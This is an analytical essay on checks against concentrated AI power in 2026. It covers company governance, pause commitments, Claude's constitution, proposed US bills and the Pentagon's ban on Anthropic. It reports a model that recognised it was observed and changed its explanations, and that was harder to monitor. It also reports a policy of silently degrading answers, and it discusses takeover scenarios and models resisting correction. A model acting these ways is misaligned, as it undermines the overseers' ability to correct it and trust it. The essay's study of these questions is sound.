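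The trust also has less control over the board than its apparent majority suggests. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) attributes four of the seven directors to the trust. But the trust elects only three of them by itself, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. It nominates a fourth, whose vote could break a tie, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The law professor Stavros Gadinis notes that trustees who disagreed with the board might therefore be unable to replace a majority of it. The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them.

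A republican could read this as encroachment, since the founders secured a voting majority just before outsiders could buy in. But without the founders' share, ordinary investors would have controlled general votes, which would have been worse for the company's stated purpose because they mostly want profits. The pressure to earn money is strong. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. The founders' share protects the company's mission from investors, but it is left to the trust to protect the mission from the founders, who can outvote the trust with their employees' help.

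### A promise to pause and a constitution for Claude

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited this decision when it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026).

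Anthropic still argued for caution, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes him as believing that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. But no company has to follow his appeal, whereas outsiders could at least see from the old policy what Anthropic had promised to do and when.

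Anthropic had also published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. This long document sets out how Claude should behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The reasoning closely follows La Boétie's, since Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that a tyrant needs.

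This rule could help protect against a single executive or government customer who tried to use an existing model for a coup. It offers much less protection against whoever controls training. The constitution asks Claude not to resist correction or retraining, for the good reason that developers need to be able to fix a model that has gone wrong. Claude may refuse an order from Anthropic's leaders, but it should not stop them from training a successor that would obey. The remaining check is the engineers who would have to do that training, and that check will weaken as AI takes over more of their work. The rule also depends on Claude having been successfully trained to follow it, which only tests of the model's behaviour can establish.

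### Google and xAI

Google has made simpler promises. La Nación reports that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed those exclusions in February 2025. Its AI laboratory DeepMind had sought a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Two of Google's founders still hold just over half the votes in its parent company, so founder control is not unique to Anthropic.

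Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but the company gave up that status the next year. It has been part of SpaceX, which Musk also runs, since February 2026. Less public evidence exists about limits at xAI than at OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because xAI has announced fewer of them. Counting broken promises would therefore make companies that promise little look the most reliable.

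### Hall's charge of enlightened absolutism

A week after Anthropic published Claude's constitution, the political economist Andy Hall argued in *The Enlightened Absolutists* that it was not a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at will. Hall compared the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who opposed torture and corresponded with Voltaire. Frederick left no institutions that would make his successors govern as he had, and twenty years after Frederick's death, Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army in a few weeks.

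Hall takes three tests from the history of constitutions: power should be divided, limits should be self-enforcing, and institutions should outlast the people who created them.

Claude's constitution fails all three. Anthropic as a whole does somewhat better, since it divides power, though unequally, between the founders and the trust. The trust could also outlast the founders. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in their voting group for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears. The trust would then be the strongest body in the company. This partly answers Hall's question about what would happen to Anthropic's values after a stock market listing or a change of leaders. But the trust will be weakest while the founders are in charge, and that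 period could easily include the years when AI becomes powerful enough to make a coup possible.

Anthropic does worst on the test of self-enforcement, because its founders would lose little by breaking a promise unless employees, customers or the trust punished them for it.

A drug company that behaves badly faces lawsuits and rivals, but Hall argues that an AI developer far enough ahead might outmanoeuvre the boards, courts and competitors that normally restrain companies. Hall quotes Amodei as agreeing that ordinary corporate governance is "unlikely to be up to the task". If so, the limits have to be in place before the technology arrives. Hall also argues that companies need not leave regulation to the government, because a company can give an outside body power over itself by contract.

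Hall proposes starting with an external board of five to seven people that could see internal deliberations and delay any deployment by 90 days. A board vote or an employee petition could trigger the delay. This would have been a stronger check than anything Anthropic had at the time, but it would have to cover internal use as well as public releases, because Forethought's scenarios mostly involve powerful models that a company uses internally. Hall's example of a contractual check is Meta's Oversight Board, which Hall helped design. That board can overturn Meta's decisions about individual posts, but its policy advice is not binding.

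Hall receives consulting income from Meta, an Anthropic competitor, and from the crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz, which funds the campaign against strict AI regulation. Hall disclosed both and says the essay is independent of them. Readers don't need to trust anyone's motives to check the essay's main claim, which is that Anthropic can rewrite the constitution alone.

### The training delay

Companies sometimes restrain themselves when nobody can make them, and this is the best evidence against Gordon's premise. According to thezvi, Anthropic's October filing treated slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together. But on 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic slowed down alone. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six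 weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Anthropic therefore did more than it had told investors to expect. It had also kept its limits on military use after the Pentagon blacklisted it. A strong version of the fourth premise, that companies never keep a costly limit unless outsiders enforce it, is false.

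Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and rivals are still training their own models. The delay could still be useful if the security work needed the extra time.

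The delay also shows that Anthropic's leaders are willing to use their discretion well, but it does not limit that discretion. Amodei chose when the pause would begin and can choose when it ends. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing he promised the company would take "as long as is necessary" over safety and would not bend to business or political pressure. He may well mean it, just as Brockman and Sutskever had allowed that Musk meant what he said.

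### What the embedded evaluators can publish

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, an outside evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

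Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two have similar access to information, but bank examiners have more power behind them. A bank examiner works for an agency that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank must let the examiner in. Evaluators at AI companies are there by agreement, and their main power is to tell other people what they found.

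Outside evaluators can make a company's promise more credible, even if they cannot order it to do anything, by making a secret breach more likely to be discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a promise to pause would cost a company $6 billion, and that it would lose $10 billion in customers and staff if people discovered that it had secretly broken the promise. If the chance of discovery is 30 per cent, the expected loss from cheating is $3 billion, less than the $6 billion the company saves by cheating. If evaluators raise the chance to 90 per cent, the expected loss is $9 billion, and the promise becomes self-enforcing because the company does better to keep it.

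The calculation fails if customers and staff do not care about the promise, or if the company can change it openly instead of breaking it in secret. Anthropic publicly dropped its commitments to pause, so an evaluator could not have made the change more visible.

### Who can change, enforce and break each limit

The limits differ most in how much the company needs anyone else's agreement to escape them.

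| Limit | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board, 2019–23 | The board | The board, by dismissing the chief executive | Low in practice, because staff and the main investor backed him |
| OpenAI's agreement of October 2025 | OpenAI, if the attorneys general accept | Two attorneys general and the foundation | Possibly high, because a state could sue |
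| Anthropic's trust | The founders and employees together | The trustees, by replacing some directors | Moderate, because directors could lose their seats |
| Anthropic's commitments to pause, 2023–26 | Anthropic | Nobody outside the company | Low to moderate, through criticism or resignations |
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic | Anthropic, and Claude if it refuses | Low if nobody finds out |
| Embedded evaluators' access | The company and the evaluators | The evaluators, by publishing | Depends on how the public and staff react |
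| Google's exclusions on weapons and surveillance, 2018–25 | Google | Nobody outside the company | Low to moderate, through staff protests |
| xAI's public benefit status, 2023–24 | Its owners | Its shareholders, in court | Low, because the owners could drop it |

Anthropic, Google and xAI have dropped most of the limits they could remove alone, apart from Claude's constitution, which is less than a year old. The 2025 agreement, which two state governments can enforce, is still in place. The fourth premise predicts this pattern, but there are only a handful of cases, and the 2025 agreement has had little time to fail.

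### Innocent reasons for breaking a promise

Companies may also have changed these commitments for respectable reasons, such as new information. In July 2017 Sutskever believed that AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. Anthropic's current spending commitments, nearly all for computing, are about 90 times that. A non-profit that planned to rely on donations could not have kept up with such costs, whatever its founders wanted, and people who learn that they have misjudged a problem should change their plans.

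Competition is another obstacle. A careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless one, which could leave everyone less safe. Hall proposes that a company promise to accept outside review, with the power to halt its work, if its named rivals accept the same. The company would give up little if the rivals refused. The promise would also show whether competition was the real obstacle, because a company that refused to make it could not blame its rivals.

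Even when a company has an innocent reason for dropping a limit, the people relying on that limit lose its protection. Companies could have foreseen competition when they made their promises, and a promise to pause is most likely to be needed when rivals are close behind, so it should not lapse for that reason. But some decisions have kept or strengthened limits, which we would not expect if the companies were only looking for excuses. OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the non-profit's control in 2025, when two attorneys general could have taken it to court. Anthropic gave evaluators access and delayed a training run within ten months of dropping its commitments to pause, although no one could have forced it to do either or could stop it from changing its mind.

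## Proposals for checking the power that AI confers

If companies tend to drop limits they can remove on their own, a lasting limit has to involve someone outside the company. Researchers, politicians and AI companies proposed many such arrangements in 2026. Madison's test of means and motives applies to all of them.

### Ball's balance of power

*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Dean Ball, 2026) opens with Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers", meaning written constitutional limits, are enough to hold back the "encroaching spirit of power". The essay launched the blog of Ball's OpenAI team, which studies how free societies could adapt to advanced AI. Ball states that the views in it are personal.

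Ball starts from Hume's remark that rulers have only opinion to support them. If AI ended rulers' need for cooperative soldiers, officials and taxpayers, the public might lose its bargaining power even if elections continued. Ball's team considers this the largest and most serious category of risk from AI in the long run.

On Ball's reading, the American founders wanted to stop any one body from dominating the others. They borrowed their metaphors from Newton's physics, and the bodies in a solar system are unequal, with moons orbiting planets and planets orbiting a sun. Ball therefore doesn't conclude that power should be spread as thinly as possible. Applied to AI, the founders' aim rules out both a world where any malicious person can easily harm millions and one where a few companies control the economy. Ball wants collective action against a small number of serious risks, kept as narrow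 as possible. People should be able to use AI anonymously in many settings, but acts by an AI system that could injure bystanders should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation.

These are sensible aims, and Ball admits that they conflict. But they are principles for a research programme, so they don't settle who would decide that OpenAI had become too powerful, or what that person could do about it. Traceability comes closest to a working check, because a court can only punish someone it can identify. It would also let whoever kept the records watch people, which is presumably why Ball wants privacy built in from the start.

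### Open models and a research commons

Open-weight models disperse power in a way that is hard to reverse, because a developer can cut off a customer who uses its online service but not one who has downloaded a model and runs it on their own machines. Customers also have a motive to switch if a developer mistreats them, so this check on companies works without a regulator. It depends on open-weight models staying close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the gap at about four months, and Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a similar estimate from Mozilla, made in September.

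The entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that outsiders need more than access to models that others have finished. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and the universities that made many of the early breakthroughs can no longer work at that level. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which the company could silently worsen a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. Republican political theory makes the same objection to a master who relents but was free not to.

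Konwinski proposes a research commons with frontier-scale computing power, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies. Konwinski concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories, but researchers with less computing power might find methods that those with more overlook. The commons could also train people who can check a company's claims without working for it.

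The funding is a weak point, because a commons that took AI companies' money would be badly placed to write rules that bind them. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, argues that universities already have this problem because they rely on the companies for computing power and research credits. Stanger would rather have public libraries and other local bodies run small AI systems, connected by open protocols. Each system would have a limited job and would shut down after, say, three years unless the library's board voted to renew it. Users could take their accumulated history to another provider, as they can with a phone number. Stanger estimates that a first group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years.

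The renewal rule is good because the system, like a Roman dictator's authority, ends unless somebody acts to continue it. But a county library's AI could not stop a company or an army from misusing a far stronger AI. The main benefit of the library's system would be to give people an alternative.

Openness also has a drawback that Stanger and Ball both recognise. Stanger wants people to prove who they are before they can use the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a pathogen. A company can check identities on its own service, but nobody can check them when people run a model on their own computers. Those users can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

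### Several suppliers and shared access

A government that buys all its AI from one company depends on that company, and a secret loyalty in that company's model could affect every department. Buying from several companies reduces both dangers. Whether it also restrains the government depends on how officials use the models.

Suppose three companies supply models, and each model has a 10 per cent chance of carrying out an unlawful order it should refuse. If all three models must agree to a sensitive order, and their errors are independent, an unlawful order has a 0.1 per cent chance of going through. If officials can take the order to whichever model will accept it, the chance rises to about 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single supplier. Real errors would overlap because developers use similar data and methods, so both figures exaggerate the effect of having three suppliers.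 Officials in a hurry would prefer to choose among the models. Congress could make agreement by all three a condition of an agency's funding, though it would need a way to check whether the agency complied.

Legislators and auditors would need capable AI of their own to do that. At present, the executive branch gets early access to some models. According to Stanger, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to models chosen by the National Security Agency (NSA) for up to 30 days before release. The selection tests are classified, and the administration decided not to publish the framework for implementing the order.

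Congress could ask for the same access for its own staff and auditors, but party loyalty would make members less willing to use it when their own party held the presidency. A rule letting a minority of a committee request the tests, like the German rule on official inquiries, would partly solve that problem.

Andy Hall raises a different problem in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*. The company that built an AI agent's model can still change how the agent behaves today, whoever is using it. A committee that used an AI company's own model to investigate that company couldn't be sure the model was helping as well as it could. Hall wants something like a lawyer's duty to a client, with technical safeguards that would expose a breach. Until those exist, a committee could at least use a competitor's model.

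### Licensing and blocking powers in Congress

Most of the previous proposals give people alternatives, but several bills would let the US government stop a dangerous model. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate for binding government standards, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. Senator Adam Schiff gave the usual reason for government oversight in October. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that he thinks the profit motive is too strong and a company that puts safety first risks falling behind those that don't. President Trump prefers voluntary commitments, and described one agreement with the industry as "morally binding".

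None of these proposals is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills. The table adds a draft that Anthropic circulated and a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary blocks its release |
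| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | It withholds the approval every advanced model needs |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | It blocks a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department persuades a federal court |
| National AI Charter Act | Government testing facilities | It withholds approval from a high-risk system |

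The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most power of these proposals. It would allow the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and to require human oversight of AI research. Its sponsors also promise fines for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. If downloadable models stayed about four months behind closed ones, anyone could by then have downloaded models as capable as those that companies had released more than a year earlier.

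Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a legal requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might be able to do the testing itself, faster and more independently than private firms. The institute thinks the whole scheme depends on liability, which would make companies pay for severe harm. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Injured people would then have a reason and a way to enforce the rules even if officials did nothing, but liability can't help if someone seizes power and the courts stop working.

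Officials might well do nothing, since the Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure and would be unlikely to block a model the president wanted. State governments are therefore a useful second line of enforcement, as the attorneys general showed when they examined OpenAI's restructuring. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have replaced a "patchwork" of state rules with one national standard. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

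Anthropic's draft focuses much more on restraining the government. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer. Critics noticed that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of releasing the model. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, by the end of November Amodei was proposing that the government have authority to block models that fail independent tests.

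Jayapal's framework is the only one of the five that mainly targets the companies' size. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that under it, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and would need to renew its charter every ten years. This would prevent the owners of chips and data centres from also controlling the models. But Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. American state legislatures once granted corporate charters one at a time, and companies courted or bribed politicians to get them. An AI company whose survival depended on a vote in Congress would have a strong reason to do the same.

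### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, as Anthropic already asks of Claude in its constitution. This would restore some of the protection lost when AI replaces soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. It works only if the models actually refuse and whoever controls their training wants them to.

The published results are only indirect evidence about whether models would refuse the instructions they should refuse. Tom's Hardware reports that on one of OpenAI's internal tests of models operating a computer, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI presented Astra as better at following instructions and respecting boundaries, and a model can be excellent at following instructions but bad at recognising the few it should refuse. OpenAI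 also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model sometimes recognised that it was being observed and changed its explanations accordingly.

Hall's experiments test whether a model's values remain stable. In one, agents given tedious, repetitive work were more likely to start voicing grievances in Marxist terms. Hall interprets this as a change in persona that could affect what the agents do, not as a sign of consciousness or rebellion. In another, AI recommendations on shareholder votes matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse them. Someone trying to seize power could likewise adjust the wording of a request to get a model's help. None of the experiments presented a model with a plausible coup, so they don't show how often it would refuse to join one.

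Even a perfectly trained model would have to recognise an unlawful order. That would be easy if a general told it to arrest the legislature, but much harder if two officials claimed to have won the same election. Developers could tell the model to follow the courts, but courts can be slow, and a ruler may have filled them with allies.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, the state and enterprises, with each of the four checking the others. But the people who train a system give it its motives, so a model is a doubtful check on the company or army that trained it. Madison could rely on a senator's ambition to check the president because the president hadn't given the senator that ambition. The proposal could work better if an outside body, such as a court or a legislature's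 auditors, had to approve any change in what the model would refuse to do.

Some of the other proposals would make refusal less useful. A government that couldn't get a cooperative model from one supplier could try another, or download an open-weight model and train it to obey. Refusal would restrain a government only if every model capable of the job refused.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

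In 2026 the US government punished a company for keeping limits on how its AI could be used. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of its models, but the company kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products, and forbade contractors to use them in Pentagon work.

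Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In a statement before the ban, it said it had offered to help improve this reliability, and that as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' use of its models. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's chief executive also called the government's threats contradictory, because in one the government treated the company as a security risk and in another it treated Claude as essential to national security.

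The Pentagon's case also has support from republican principles. Voters choose the president and Congress decides which kinds of surveillance and weapons are legal, but nobody elected Anthropic's directors. If a supplier can forbid a lawful operation, a private company has a veto over national defence, and the next supplier to claim one might have worse motives. The appeals court in Washington accepted the practical part of this argument when it upheld the ban.

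The court's reasoning could affect other contractors. The law concerns the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic had done so by training restrictions into Claude, whether or not it meant any harm. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the government could now blacklist any contractor for openly enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked. In National Law Review's example, a software company might now count as a supply chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay. Anthropic said in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gave officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

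Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the California court that struck down the parallel designation found that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out. The Washington judges found instead that the contract dispute had caused the ban. The two courts disagreed about the government's reasons even after months of argument, which suggests how hard it would be for a model to judge an official's motives in the middle of an operation.

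The full D.C. Circuit may rehear Anthropic's case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government urged the court in November not to, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

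Anthropic was entitled to refuse a contract it disliked, and the Pentagon was entitled to buy from someone else. But the ban also restricted what other companies could use in their work for the Pentagon. Such a penalty makes refusal a weaker check, since the next company will think about the penalty before it objects. Anthropic survived because it had many other customers, and the court noted reports that its valuation had passed $900 billion since the ban. The private wealth that worries republicans had made the company independent enough to say no. A small supplier that depended on Pentagon contracts would probably have given in.

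### Who checks the government's checkers

The bills would give the same executive branch much more authority over AI companies. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects that authority to shift towards the security agencies whether or not Congress acts. Modern states have repeatedly taken control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on force. Governments failed to contain encryption, but advanced AI is easier to control because it depends on huge data centres and on investors who need the government's goodwill.

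Leicht argues that the process has already begun, though no law requires it. Officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to one of its cybersecurity programmes, told OpenAI to hold back a series of models, and took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market by imposing export controls. Leicht thinks these officials are acting out of fear of real dangers, not plotting. But each scare adds a restriction, and critics usually get only part of it reversed, as in Higgs's ratchet. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration did lift the export controls, so they are evidence both for and against Leicht's account. Leicht would reply that no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking the government first.

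Secrecy could make a shift of power to security agencies permanent. Once the important facts are classified, only those agencies can claim to understand the risks, and critics can't test the claim. An agency with the best AI could also use it to monitor AI chips and rival developers, and so keep its lead.

Leicht thinks the case for some government control is too strong to defeat, and so wants that control to be divided. Leicht would keep civilian agencies involved, because Congress can supervise them more easily, and would have Congress pass a modest bill soon, because laws written in a panic tend to give the executive more power, as the Patriot Act did after the September 2001 attacks. Leicht also wants whistleblowers to be protected and outside evaluators to become good enough that nobody can say only the NSA is competent. Hashim and colleagues report that in December the White House gave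 developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, so some officials evidently want outside help.

Leicht also mentions the US agency that investigates transport accidents, which can demand evidence but can't issue regulations. A similar body for AI would have little power to abuse, but it would share the weakness of Pennsylvania's council of censors, which relied on others to act on its findings.

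It may be possible to combine the bills' strengths by letting the Commerce Department stop a model immediately for, say, 30 days, but requiring it to convince a court before extending the stop. The public would have protection while the court decided, and an official who wanted to punish a company would soon have to produce evidence. A written procedure might leave the government with less power than it has now. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current practice, and a company can challenge a formal refusal more easily than a phone call asking it to wait.

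### Whether any division could survive superintelligence

All of these checks work only if a court, a legislature or a rival can still make the holder of the most powerful AI obey. Some people doubt that anyone could do so once superintelligence exists. If a government laboratory built it and the head of the project decided to keep control, the president could send troops to seize the data centres, but the AI could defeat them, and Congress has even less force to use. Democracy would continue only if the person in control allowed it, whichever country had built the system and however faithfully the system followed orders. Even if that person ruled kindly, everyone else would depend on their goodwill, with no prospect of escape.

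The argument allows two exceptions. Progress might be slow and control widely spread at every stage, so that no new system could overpower all the existing ones together. Alternatively, the superintelligence might protect democracy and refuse orders to end it. It would then have to resist any attempt to change that commitment, so its makers couldn't correct it if they got it wrong. A small group would also have chosen its values.

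Anyone who finds both exceptions unlikely has a reason not to build superintelligence for now. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that their definition of superintelligence includes systems capable of "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", so the ban would cover the danger of a coup as well as an accident.

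Amodei replied in November that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, Common Dreams reports. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. These are serious objections to a ban, but they don't answer the argument about control. Keeping superintelligence from a foreign dictator would not restrain its owner at home, and a system that is safe in the sense of doing what its owner wants can still make that owner impossible to remove.

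A better reply is that the first exception may be achievable. Open-weight models are close behind the leaders for now, and governments could try to keep progress slow enough for rivals and institutions to keep up. One way would be the SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities. Another is Amodei's suggested rule that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A 90-day wait would give followers about three-quarters of the time they now need to catch up, provided the rule didn't slow them equally. It would help much less against a lead in computing power, or if AI research sped up so much that even a short lead was decisive.

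A ban on superintelligence would also need enforcers. They would have to monitor large data centres around the world, which is a lot of power to give anyone, and the job would probably fall to the security agencies that worry Leicht. But inspectors without superintelligence would still depend on budgets, courts and staff, so the older checks would still work on them. Getting other countries to accept inspection would be harder than checking the inspectors. President Trump has said the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world is a hoax, and a ban that only the United States obeyed would leave other governments to decide whether to build superintelligence.
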